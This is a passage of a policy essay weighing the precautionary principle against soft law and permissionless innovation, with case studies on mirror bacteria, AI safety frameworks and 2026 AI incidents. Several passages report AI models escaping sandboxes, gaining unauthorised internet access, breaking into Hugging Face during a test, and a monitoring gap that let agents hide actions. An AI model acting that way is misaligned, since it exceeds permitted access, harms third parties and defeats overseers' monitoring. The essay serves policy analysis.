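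The argument shows why rules that stop most people may not be enough, but it is a much weaker case for building such a surveillance state now. A government that could watch everyone might also become impossible to remove, and permanent worldwide tyranny would itself be a catastrophe. Restricting a few dangerous materials or projects would give up less, and officials could lift the restrictions if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

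### Does precaution forbid everything?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejected the strong principle because of the same difficulty, that a precaution can create dangers of its own. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argued that it "leads in no direction at all", because every course, including doing nothing, creates some risk. This is different from objecting that the principle makes governments too cautious.

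A strong precautionary rule forbids releasing a model like Mythos Preview, because criminals might use it to break into hospital computer systems. The rule also forbids withholding the model, because hospitals might then leave security flaws unfixed. People who think the principle gives a clear answer usually consider the dangers of the new technology and forget the dangers it would remove. Sunstein attributed some of this neglect to a false belief that nature is benign.

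Taleb and colleagues reply that he fails to separate local harms from global ruin. This distinction helps when only one option could lead to ruin, but not when both could, and a sufficiently inventive critic can always describe how a precaution might end in disaster. Neil Manson, another philosopher, made this point in 2002 against versions of the principle that apply whenever catastrophe is merely possible.

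Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* treats the principle as a template with three parts: how bad the harm is, how much evidence of it is required, and what precaution to take. Whoever fills in the template must respect proportionality, which a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* divides into two requirements. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not both recommend a precaution and recommend against it. Efficiency means that it must favor cheaper precautions.

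Consistency mostly requires people to choose a sensible standard of evidence. If any imaginable chain of events is enough, a ban on making a dangerous virus fails, because someone can imagine the ban causing a catastrophe. Steel favours requiring a scientifically plausible mechanism. Biologists can explain step by step how an engineered virus might cause a pandemic. If nobody can explain comparably how the ban would cause a catastrophe, the rule supports the ban without also condemning it. Efficiency then requires considering whether a cheaper measure, such as checking who orders the DNA, would work as well.

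Sunstein himself came to accept a limited principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which people cannot assign probabilities. He still wanted governments to consider what precautions would cost and what dangers they might create.

*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* raises difficulties for versions of the principle that override ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A rule that always puts avoiding catastrophe first has trouble allowing even a tiny increase in catastrophic risk in exchange for an enormous everyday benefit. Steel's efficiency requirement does not settle this, because it is only a way to choose among precautions and does not determine how much society should give up for the least burdensome one that works.

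Sunstein's objection defeats a general duty to prevent every possible harm, but not a rule that covers only irreversible catastrophes with a plausible mechanism, where the precaution creates no comparable danger and sacrifices fairly small benefits. For synthetic biology and AI, this rule would support targeted restrictions much more often than a halt to either field. When a precaution would sacrifice large benefits, the rule gives no clear answer, and governments have to weigh those benefits against the risk.

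### Mirror life

The best current test of this narrower rule is the mirror bacterium, which does not exist. Many biological molecules can take two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would work like an ordinary one, but with every such molecule reversed.

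The reversal could be dangerous because living things recognise one another by shape. Immune receptors and digestive enzymes often cannot bind to mirror-image molecules, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria would probably struggle to do so too. A mirror bacterium would find less food it could use, but The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports the scientists' view that a sufficiently robust one might still thrive if it escaped the laboratory. It could then infect people, animals and plants, and no one would have a proven way to remove it.

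In December 2024, 38 scientists described this danger in *Science*, alongside a 299-page technical report. They said nobody should create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safety features, unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. According to UNIAN's *"Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі*, they asked funders not to support such work but wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue. They thought the first mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

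Several of the scientists had once hoped to build mirror organisms. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a large American grant for mirror-cell research, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*. People who argue against their own research programme deserve more attention than rivals who would gain from its closure.

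The proposed ban satisfies Gardiner's conditions unusually well. The probability of disaster is unknown, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and biologists can describe how it could happen. The ban would also sacrifice few benefits. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make many of them without a living mirror cell. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror cells with nuclear weapons, which already existed and gave their owners a strategic advantage when experts raised the alarm.

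There are still reasons to doubt the danger. British scientific advisers noted that a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to the KZ24 news report *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Experiments on mirror molecules can reduce the uncertainty. But waiting for proof would defeat the purpose of precaution, because the only complete test is to make the organism that the scientists want everyone to avoid making.

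Another objection, which the essay *Mirror Life* attributes to the biotechnology writer Alexander Titus, is that recombinant DNA, modified crops and synthetic cells all prompted calls for bans or moratoria, but the predicted disasters never came. That record is a fair reason to examine new warnings sceptically. It is weaker evidence about mirror bacteria, because the feature that makes them worrying, their reversed molecular structure, exists in no known organism.

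In a June 2026 article, Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall applied a set of questions about risk and benefit to mirror organisms and concluded that nobody should make them. Both had defended gain-of-function research. In *More tedium to call out*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and critic of that research, argues that this is inconsistent because gain-of-function research fails the same questions. Whether or not he is right about that research, scientists find it easier to accept precaution when few of them have much to lose from it.

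Calls for limits have nevertheless grown more specific. Researchers met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, then in Manchester, and in Singapore in September 2026. BBC Science Focus reported that the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several of its parts, including enzymes. This gradual progress makes it hard to decide where a ban should begin. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure in cells that builds proteins, could help to manufacture drugs but would also be a major step towards a mirror cell.

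RAND, an American research organisation, published a strategy in July 2026 to stop anyone from creating mirror life. Its researchers argued that adapting the rules as the science develops would offer little protection, because there may be few warning signs and containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. Their main recommendation, as summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, is that the United States work openly with other scientific powers, especially China. An agreement among allies alone could start the competition it was meant to prevent.

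By May 2026 the scientists' voluntary pause had held, according to Mint. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the scientists had said they were at least ten years from success. Mint's explanation is more useful, and it credits the pause to five conditions: the field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, it was small enough to coordinate, its pioneers were willing to change course, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, and no state had staked its position on developing it first. Advanced AI doesn't meet at least the conditions on size and money. The mirror-life pause also fits the narrower claim about public pressure, because the scientists had no powerful industry to defeat.

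The most concrete government measure so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in that category. Institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write the requirements into their awards.

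This is a binding condition on federal money, adopted years before anyone is likely to make the organism, but it leaves much of the danger uncovered. The policy generally exempts purely computational research, so a scientist could still design a mirror organism on a computer. It only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar controls, so a laboratory with only private funding could still try to build a mirror bacterium without breaking the policy. According to the policy, stopping dangerous work by all American organisations would require further legislation.

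## The case that statutes are too slow and softer rules should do the work

Further legislation may take years, and Gary Marchant doubts that anyone should wait for it. He and Wendell Wallach, an American scholar of technology ethics, expect legislatures to pass either nothing or laws that soon go out of date. They want to rely mainly on standards, codes of conduct, insurance conditions and funding terms instead.

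Marchant's main example is nanotechnology. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalled that 15 years earlier some people had insisted that only hard law could govern it. The United States still had no statute specific to nanotechnology when he wrote. In 2019 he had argued that AI would be at least as hard to regulate, because it cuts across industries and agencies, and because some worries about it, such as mass unemployment, fall outside every regulator's authority. He expected piecemeal regulation at best, unless a disaster provoked a "drastic and no doubt poorly-matched" response.

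Marchant and Wallach accepted in *Coordinating Technology Governance* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015) that government regulation must still play an essential part. They proposed a coordinating committee for each new technology that would try soft law first and turn to legislation only if soft law proved impossible or insufficient. Nanotechnology already had more than a dozen voluntary schemes, and nobody was reconciling them. Funding such a committee is awkward, however. The closest precedent, the International Council on Nanotechnology, got most of its money from industry members who paid $50,000 a year, and some campaign groups were reluctant to join.

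### Compliance without a statute

Soft law works mainly through people who control something that a company or scientist needs.

Private technical standards are voluntary, but if a product injures someone, a court may treat the maker's failure to follow a well-known standard as evidence of carelessness. Business customers can also refuse to buy from a supplier that has no certificate of compliance.

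A company that publicly adopts a code of conduct and then ignores it may be deceiving its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can take action against deception. But the agency can't bring such a charge against a company that has promised nothing, and a company that regrets its promise can openly withdraw it.

Insurers pay when things go wrong, so they have a reason to demand precautions. Some insured nanotechnology companies only if they ran risk management programmes. Journals can put pressure on scientists, as research funders do, and the leading ones publish stem cell research only if the researchers show that they followed agreed standards. Funders and journals can't put this pressure on a company that trains an AI model with its investors' money, because it needs neither grants nor publications.

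All these methods depend on the same comparison. A company that cares only about profit will comply when

c < p × L

where c is the cost of complying, L is what the company loses if someone discovers a breach, and p is the probability of discovery. Suppose a safety code costs $2 million a year, a cancelled insurance policy would cost the company $50 million, and the insurer has a 10% chance of noticing a breach. The expected loss is $5 million, so it pays to comply. If the code instead required a delay that cost $500 million in sales, the insurer's threat would be far too small. Marchant recognises the problem. In the Carnegie Council article he wrote that guidelines work better when every company has a reason to follow them, and that it is harder to get AI companies to follow guidelines that hurt their profits.

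Fear of legislation can give companies a reason to follow soft law. Video game publishers created their own age-rating system to avoid government regulation, according to *Soft law 2.0*, an article on soft law for AI. This is a problem for Marchant's argument, because an industry won't fear legislation if everyone expects the legislature to do nothing. Lawsuits and consumer protection cases also depend on hard law. Soft law needs courts and regulators much more than it needs new statutes.

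### The survey of AI soft law

For a survey released in 2021, Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 AI soft law programmes that organisations around the world had published between 2001 and 2019. About 90% dated from 2017 to 2019, and governments had created more than a third. Only about 30% publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation, they reported in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*.

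Even this figure is generous, because it includes programmes that mentioned staff training or an internal committee as well as those that brought in outside inspectors. It is also based on what programmes published about themselves, so we cannot tell from it how many companies complied. Most of the programmes asked for little that anyone could check, since 344 were recommendations or strategies and 158 were statements of principle. Only 12 were voluntary moratoria or bans.

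Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) favoured soft law, and bias would probably have produced a number more favourable to it, so their unflattering result is more believable. They disclosed that the Charles Koch Foundation, an American funder of free-market causes, had paid for a project on AI soft law at the same university. Their survey is now out of date, because it ended before ChatGPT appeared and before AI developers wrote policies on catastrophic risk.

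### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment fixes a response in advance. In its strict form, a named capability triggers a named safeguard. A developer might promise that if a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, it will not release the model until outside testers have failed to get that help from it. People who disagree about whether or when the capability will arrive can still agree on the rule. This avoids part of the Collingridge dilemma, because nobody has to prove the danger today or adopt a safeguard before it is needed.

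The US National Academies recommended a looser version in their 2025 report on AI in the life sciences. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) reprints the recommendation, under which the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute would monitor both biological data and AI models. If scientists establish clear links between viral sequences and the severity of disease, officials should evaluate whether AI models can predict that severity or design viruses for it. If someone builds a model that could reliably generate a new virus able to replicate, officials should assess the risk that it will help someone make a weapon. AI models learn from data, so a new dataset can give early warning of a new capability.

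In these examples, each trigger leads to more monitoring or assessment and none leads to a specific safeguard, so officials could see a danger coming and still have no agreed response. The National Academies held back because they judged that the AI tools of the time could design simple molecules such as toxins but were far from designing new self-replicating pathogens, and they did not want to obstruct vaccine research over a hypothetical threat. That is a reasonable case for not imposing the safeguard yet, but a weaker one for not deciding what it will be.

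### Private regulators under public licence

An if-then rule also needs someone to decide whether a model has reached the trigger. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose giving such work to private regulators. Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies their scheme would regulate.

Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, a government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators and requires every company in the field to hire one. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, but they can lose their licences if they miss the target. Hadfield and Clark hope the fees companies pay will draw investors and engineers into regulation, so that methods of checking AI improve about as fast as AI does.

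Under one proposal, which takes biological weapons as its example, the government would set a date by which every developer of frontier models had to hire a licensed "red-teaming" company, whose staff try to make a model do what it should refuse to do. A group of experts would license only companies whose tests justified high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make biological weapons. As methods of attacking models improved, the experts could demand better tests without asking the legislature for a new law.

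One danger is that a company will choose the most lenient regulator it can find. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies that failed in the 2008 financial crisis and the underfunded official oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They also admit that competition between regulators could fail where only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. Their scheme reduces how often a legislature must act, but it still needs a statute to create the market and a government willing to cancel licences.

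That first step has been slow. Hadfield and Clark published the idea in December 2019, and California passed a partial version, SB 813, in September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These auditors may charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire one. They have some reason to do so, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case.

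Even auditors who charge nothing find it difficult to be independent. In July 2026, OpenAI's software agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit research group, investigated the attack with about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. An investigator who relies on such gifts may find it hard to continue after a hostile report, though this does not mean that METR's findings were wrong. A compulsory fee would reduce the dependence on gifts. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* recommends licensed auditors to enforce biological safeguards in frontier models, because it considers developers' voluntary frameworks too vulnerable to competition.

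### Statutes that leave the detail to a standards body

A legislature can also write a broad duty into law and let a standards body work out the technical requirements. The duty stays the same for years while engineers revise the tests. The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on this method.

China's binding measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, and a standards body then turned their broad language into numerical thresholds. Developers must test that a model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Hadfield and Clark caution that nobody yet knows how these requirements will affect the quality and cost of the systems. Still, China's speed is evidence against the idea that binding rules for AI must always come too late. Democracies may not be able to move as fast,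 because China's one-party government does not have to win over an opposition, but they could also pass broad rules and have a standards body set the details.

Delegation works best when everyone agrees on the goal. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private American organisation, wrote safety standards for the steam boilers that sometimes exploded on riverboats. Everyone wanted to prevent the explosions. But people disagree about what makes an algorithm unfair, and Hadfield and Clark object to leaving that question to committees whose members mostly work for the companies that will use the standards. The public often has to pay to read the standards, too. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on 14 AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization.

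This objection is weaker for the gravest dangers, since nearly everyone wants to prevent an engineered epidemic. But engineers cannot settle how much risk of an epidemic is acceptable, or how much useful research to give up to reduce that risk. Legislators who delegate the tests should still decide those questions in the statute.

### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

AI developers' own safety frameworks put if-then commitments into practice without a statute. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards required at each, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

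On 24 February 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped that promise. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy's argument, quoted in PC Gamer, is that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

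The argument has some force, because a pause by one company does not remove the danger from its competitors' models. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and the same reasoning would excuse a company from almost any costly promise. The pledge mattered only when keeping it would be costly, and Anthropic decided not to bear that cost alone. In the earlier formula, c had grown with the competition, while p × L had stayed small because no outsider could penalise Anthropic for changing its own policy.

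The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Few legislatures could match that pace. But because the policy was so easy to revise, its most demanding part was also easy to remove.

According to GovAI, the frameworks also served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, an effect Marchant calls the "hardening" of soft law. California now requires large developers to write, publish and implement a framework. Legislators had voluntary rules to copy, much as Congress had Kefauver's stalled bill to pass after thalidomide. But developers still write the frameworks, so they have considerable control over what they promise.

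### The training pauses of 2026

Later in 2026, developers did stop some of their work, though no statute required them to. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which it was running. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models.

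OpenAI used the September pause to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

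These pauses show that a developer can act within days, far faster than a legislature, but also how much the developer controls. OpenAI decided what to fix and when to restart, and it announced on 23 October that training had been running for three weeks. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another outside evaluator, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

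OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's broken pledge are less contradictory than they first appear. OpenAI stopped after failures in its own systems, when carrying on could have damaged its property, reputation and position in court. It lost 11 days in September. Anthropic's old pledge could have required it to pause for an unknown length of time while its rivals kept working, to prevent harm that would fall mostly on other people.

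### When voluntary rules hold

A voluntary rule is most likely to last when it imposes little burden or when rivals bear the same burden. A joint promise, such as the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, can help spread the burden among rivals, but only if each company can tell whether the others are keeping it. Someone outside the company also has to be able to detect a breach and withhold something valuable, as the stem cell journals can. Few outsiders currently have that power over AI developers. Customers and insurers could gain it, and courts may too as standards become established.

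A rule that most companies obey may not be enough when a malicious customer needs only one careless supplier, as with DNA orders. Soft law can reduce this kind of danger and provide a tested draft for a statute, but it cannot bind a company that refuses to take part. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pledge supports this view. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation across the industry.

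## The case that precaution costs more than it saves

Anthropic's complaint assumes that more regulation would make people safer. Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, thought it often made them less safe. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that societies become safe by trying new things, having small accidents and correcting the causes, and that governments prevent this learning when they forbid the trials.

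### Trial and error

Wildavsky compared anticipation, which means predicting a danger and preventing it, with resilience, which means recovering from dangers that nobody predicted and learning from them. Aaron and Adam Wildavsky explain on the economics website Econlib that anticipation works only if officials know what will go wrong, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Officials rarely know all this about a new technology. Resilience takes less foresight but more wealth, knowledge and organisation, which people can use in almost any emergency.

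On this view, economic growth itself makes people safer. In *Richer is Safer*, Wildavsky (1980) observed that safety from accident and disease had risen along with industry and wealth for a century. The Econlib article quotes an estimate that a 15% rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risks about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. If that is right, an expensive safety rule can cause more deaths than it prevents, though nobody will be able to identify the victims. A ban on new products also leaves people exposed to existing dangers, such as a disease that a new drug might have cured.

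The sociologist Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, replied that Wildavsky gave trial and error too much credit. Health has improved partly because governments looked for hazards before anyone demanded it. Short also doubted that companies learn from their errors as readily as Wildavsky's theory requires. When Frances Kelsey asked questions about thalidomide, for example, Merrell complained to her superior. Errors also often harm people who don't profit from the trial.

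### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American writer on technology policy, turned this outlook into a default rule in the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*. He argues that governments should allow a new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. This reverses the Wingspread statement by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction.

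Thierer's best example is the internet, which was closed to commercial use until the early 1990s. Few people objected, because nobody could miss online shops and search engines that did not yet exist. Opponents of a ban always have this difficulty, since legislators can hear from people a drug has harmed but not from those an uninvented drug would have saved.

He writes that precaution might still make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and he mentions government limits on owning uranium and bazookas. In the Technology Liberation Front's *How Much Precaution Is Wise?* (2019), he added that permits are easier to defend than bans because they allow some innovation. He accepted close scrutiny of large aircraft and medicines, and expected gene editing to need some controls in advance, but he opposed banning all new AI because of a science-fiction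 disaster.

If a harm must meet all five conditions, hardly any harm qualifies. An engineered pandemic would be catastrophic and irreversible, but nobody can show that one is highly probable or immediate. Thierer's examples suggest he would accept a lower probability when the harm is bad enough, since most bazooka buyers would presumably not kill anyone with one.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the most developed case of this kind about AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control.

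"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes the invention of AI methods from the adoption of AI by people and organisations. Electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factories had to change their layout to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. If adoption takes decades, regulators have more time than the speed of invention suggests.

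Narayanan and Kapoor oppose "nonproliferation", meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on models that anyone can download. They argue that enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive, because the methods for building such AI are widely known and keep getting cheaper to use. Limits would also leave many products dependent on a few models, so a flaw in one model could affect every product that uses it.

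They also expect little from training models to refuse harmful requests, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for marketing or fraud. They would rather improve email filters, browsers and other defences that work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. They expect an AI system that pursued its instructions in destructive ways to fail at minor tasks first, so that its owners would shut it down and redesign it before trusting it with anything important.

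In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor answered critics in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They acknowledged that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI, so their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Automated tools have been better than unaided people at finding software flaws for years, and anyone could download them, yet they came to be used mainly for defence. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect the move to AI to be painless, and they named hospitals, schools and power grids as poorly defended.

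### How the argument fared in 2026

The claim about adoption has held up fairly well. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Narayanan replied that handing tasks to AI does not necessarily speed up progress. He noted that many software companies already had AI writing nearly all their code but released products only moderately faster, and that it was unclear whether users were better off. But slow economic effects offer little reassurance about attacks, because a single attacker can do great damage while most offices are still learning to use AI.

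The critics' best evidence comes from the July attack on Hugging Face. The company's staff tried to analyse the intrusion with leading AI models, but the models' safety restrictions blocked the work, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The staff used GLM, a Chinese model, instead. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the Trump administration had made companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. A precaution had therefore hindered the victim of an attack. The company's recovery was a good example of resilience. It replaced the stolen credentials and improved its alarms so that a serious warning would reach someone within minutes, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

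But the attack also exposed a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They had argued that AI's risks come mainly from its deployment, yet METR reported that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Nobody had deployed them there, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. OpenAI did stop some of its work and make repairs, much as the 2025 essay predicted, but only after the test had harmed another company.

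Early results from Project Glasswing support the claim that defenders benefit from powerful AI. They also support restricting access temporarily, because the defenders had a head start only while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limits on access may help in the short run, but they think freely available models are only months behind the best ones.

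Those months matter because fixes take time to reach everyone. In autumn 2026, a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on, leaked a day before the fix was ready. In *AI #191*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought many neglected websites would probably never recover. Large companies can patch their systems quickly, but a small clinic may have no one responsible for doing so.

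### Building defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argued that society should speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, instead of slowing everything down or speeding everything up.

In biology, this means detecting outbreaks sooner, making vaccines faster and cleaning indoor air. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic sequences in sewage before hospitals fill up. Cleaning the air works even if nobody has identified the germ. Suppose each infected person infects two others. If ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light prevented 60% of those infections, each person would infect only 0.8 others on average and the outbreak would shrink. The equipment would have to be in most of the places where people infect one another, including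 homes, and it would do little against a disease that spreads by touch.

Precautionary regulation delays vaccines. American regulators authorised their first COVID-19 vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was unusually fast, but more than a million people worldwide had already died of the disease.

Defences are attractive mainly because they do not require anyone to predict who will attack or how. Their main weakness is political, since Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the American government is bad at all of these. People who distrust regulation because government is slow are therefore relying on the same government to build the defences. Mancur Olson's collective action problem applies here too, because clean air would benefit everyone only a little, so few people will campaign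 for it.

Defence and precaution also overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of biological defences includes better checks on orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. Both are precautions, and both inconvenience honest customers. The disagreement is largely about what to restrict. Narayanan and Kapoor would restrict the materials an attacker needs, not the AI model.

### Incumbents and rivals

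Critics of precaution also argue that rules protect established companies. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $10 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million. Thierer adds that established companies exploit fear of new products to protect their old ones. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that if licences left only a few developers, only those developers' staff could study the best models closely enough to do safety research.

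Large companies do not always welcome regulation, though. The drug industry fought Kefauver's bill, and sometimes companies try to weaken a rule rather than block it. In 2026 a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and Mowshowitz judged it weaker than a similar proposal, the FRONTIER Act. Companies that favour open models have interests too. After the Hugging Face attack, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share defensive tools, which Platformer regarded as mostly a lobbying effort. Legislators can protect start-ups by exempting small developers, which is reasonable where only large ones can cause grave harm. Exempting small DNA suppliers would be a mistake, because one careless firm is enough to make such harm possible.

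The other political argument is that a country which restrains itself loses to rivals that do not. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI as a normal technology but argues that their policies may be right, because the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. Thierer warns that innovators will move to countries with friendlier rules. Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about a race to the bottom. They argue that a country that adopts AI carelessly will have most of the accidents itself, and that countries never raced to build nuclear power stations as they raced to build nuclear weapons. But they apply this reasoning only to accidents with AI products, and an engineered virus would not stay in the country that made it.

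How much rivalry matters depends on what a country would give up by accepting a limit. It might lose an advantage by restricting its own hacking tools, but it would gain nothing by making a mirror bacterium first. Rivals can also accept the same limit if each can check that the other is complying, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963.

### Wrongly banning and wrongly permitting

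A government deciding on a new technology can make two mistakes. It can ban something safe and lose the benefits, or permit something dangerous and suffer the harm. Let B be the benefits lost by a wrongful ban, H the harm done by a wrongful permission, and p the probability that the technology is dangerous. If the government cares only about average losses, and a dangerous technology would bring no benefits worth counting, it should ban when

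p × H > (1 − p) × B

which is the same as

p > B / (B + H)

Suppose the technology is worth $10 billion a year if it is safe, and a one-year ban would give scientists time to find out whether it is. If it is dangerous but the damage can be reversed, the government withdraws it after the first accident, at a total cost of $50 billion. If the damage cannot be reversed, the cost is $5 trillion.

| Case | Lost by wrongly banning | Lost by wrongly permitting | Ban if the chance of danger exceeds |
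|---|---|---|---|
| One-year ban, reversible harm | $10 billion | $50 billion | about 17% |
| One-year ban, irreversible harm | $10 billion | $5 trillion | about 0.2% |
| Thirty-year ban, irreversible harm | $300 billion | $5 trillion | about 6% |

If the chance of danger is 1%, the government should permit the technology in the first case and ban it in the second. The third case shows why critics are right to ask how a ban will end. A temporary ban that the government never lifts can do more harm than it prevents, even when the technology's harm would be permanent. A government that gives extra weight to catastrophe would set all three thresholds lower.

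The formula takes p as an input, and Narayanan and Kapoor think any value of p for AI would be guesswork. But the formula still shows how much certainty each side needs. Opposing a one-year ban on a technology that could do irreversible harm requires more than 99.8% confidence that it is safe, while supporting a ban on a technology whose mistakes are easily corrected requires fairly strong evidence that it is dangerous.

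### Errors that a society can survive

People can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors, which is why Taleb and colleagues treat ruin separately from ordinary loss. Wildavsky thought a society stays safe as a whole because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. Short pointed out that this works only if one failure does not cause the others. After a steamboat's boiler exploded, the owners of other boats could inspect theirs, but an escaped virus might reach every country before anyone had worked out what went wrong.

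Critics of precaution accept it for some risks. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and he preferred anticipation when people understood both the danger and the remedy. He did not put biotechnology in that category and thought it better to deal with its problems as they arose. Short agreed that biotechnology had already spread too far to hold back. Thierer accepts bans on private stocks of uranium and some advance control of gene editing. Narayanan and Kapoor support restricting the materials and equipment needed to make a biological weapon.

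On AI, the exceptions concern loss of control. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin suggested that if milder measures seemed insufficient, governments should prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by at least 90% for a year or two. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the "normal technology" view holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems that improve themselves. In September he wrote that people could lose control if AI systems improved themselves without human involvement, and that regulating this process made more sense than regulating models by the computing power used to train them.

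## What happened when precaution was applied to earlier technologies

Whether precaution is worthwhile depends partly on how often early warnings prove right and partly on whether governments change the rules as they learn more. Gene splicing, genetically modified crops, nuclear power and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer all prompted early warnings, and governments took precautions against each, with very different results.

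### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists in California learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different sources, and used it to put foreign genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer.

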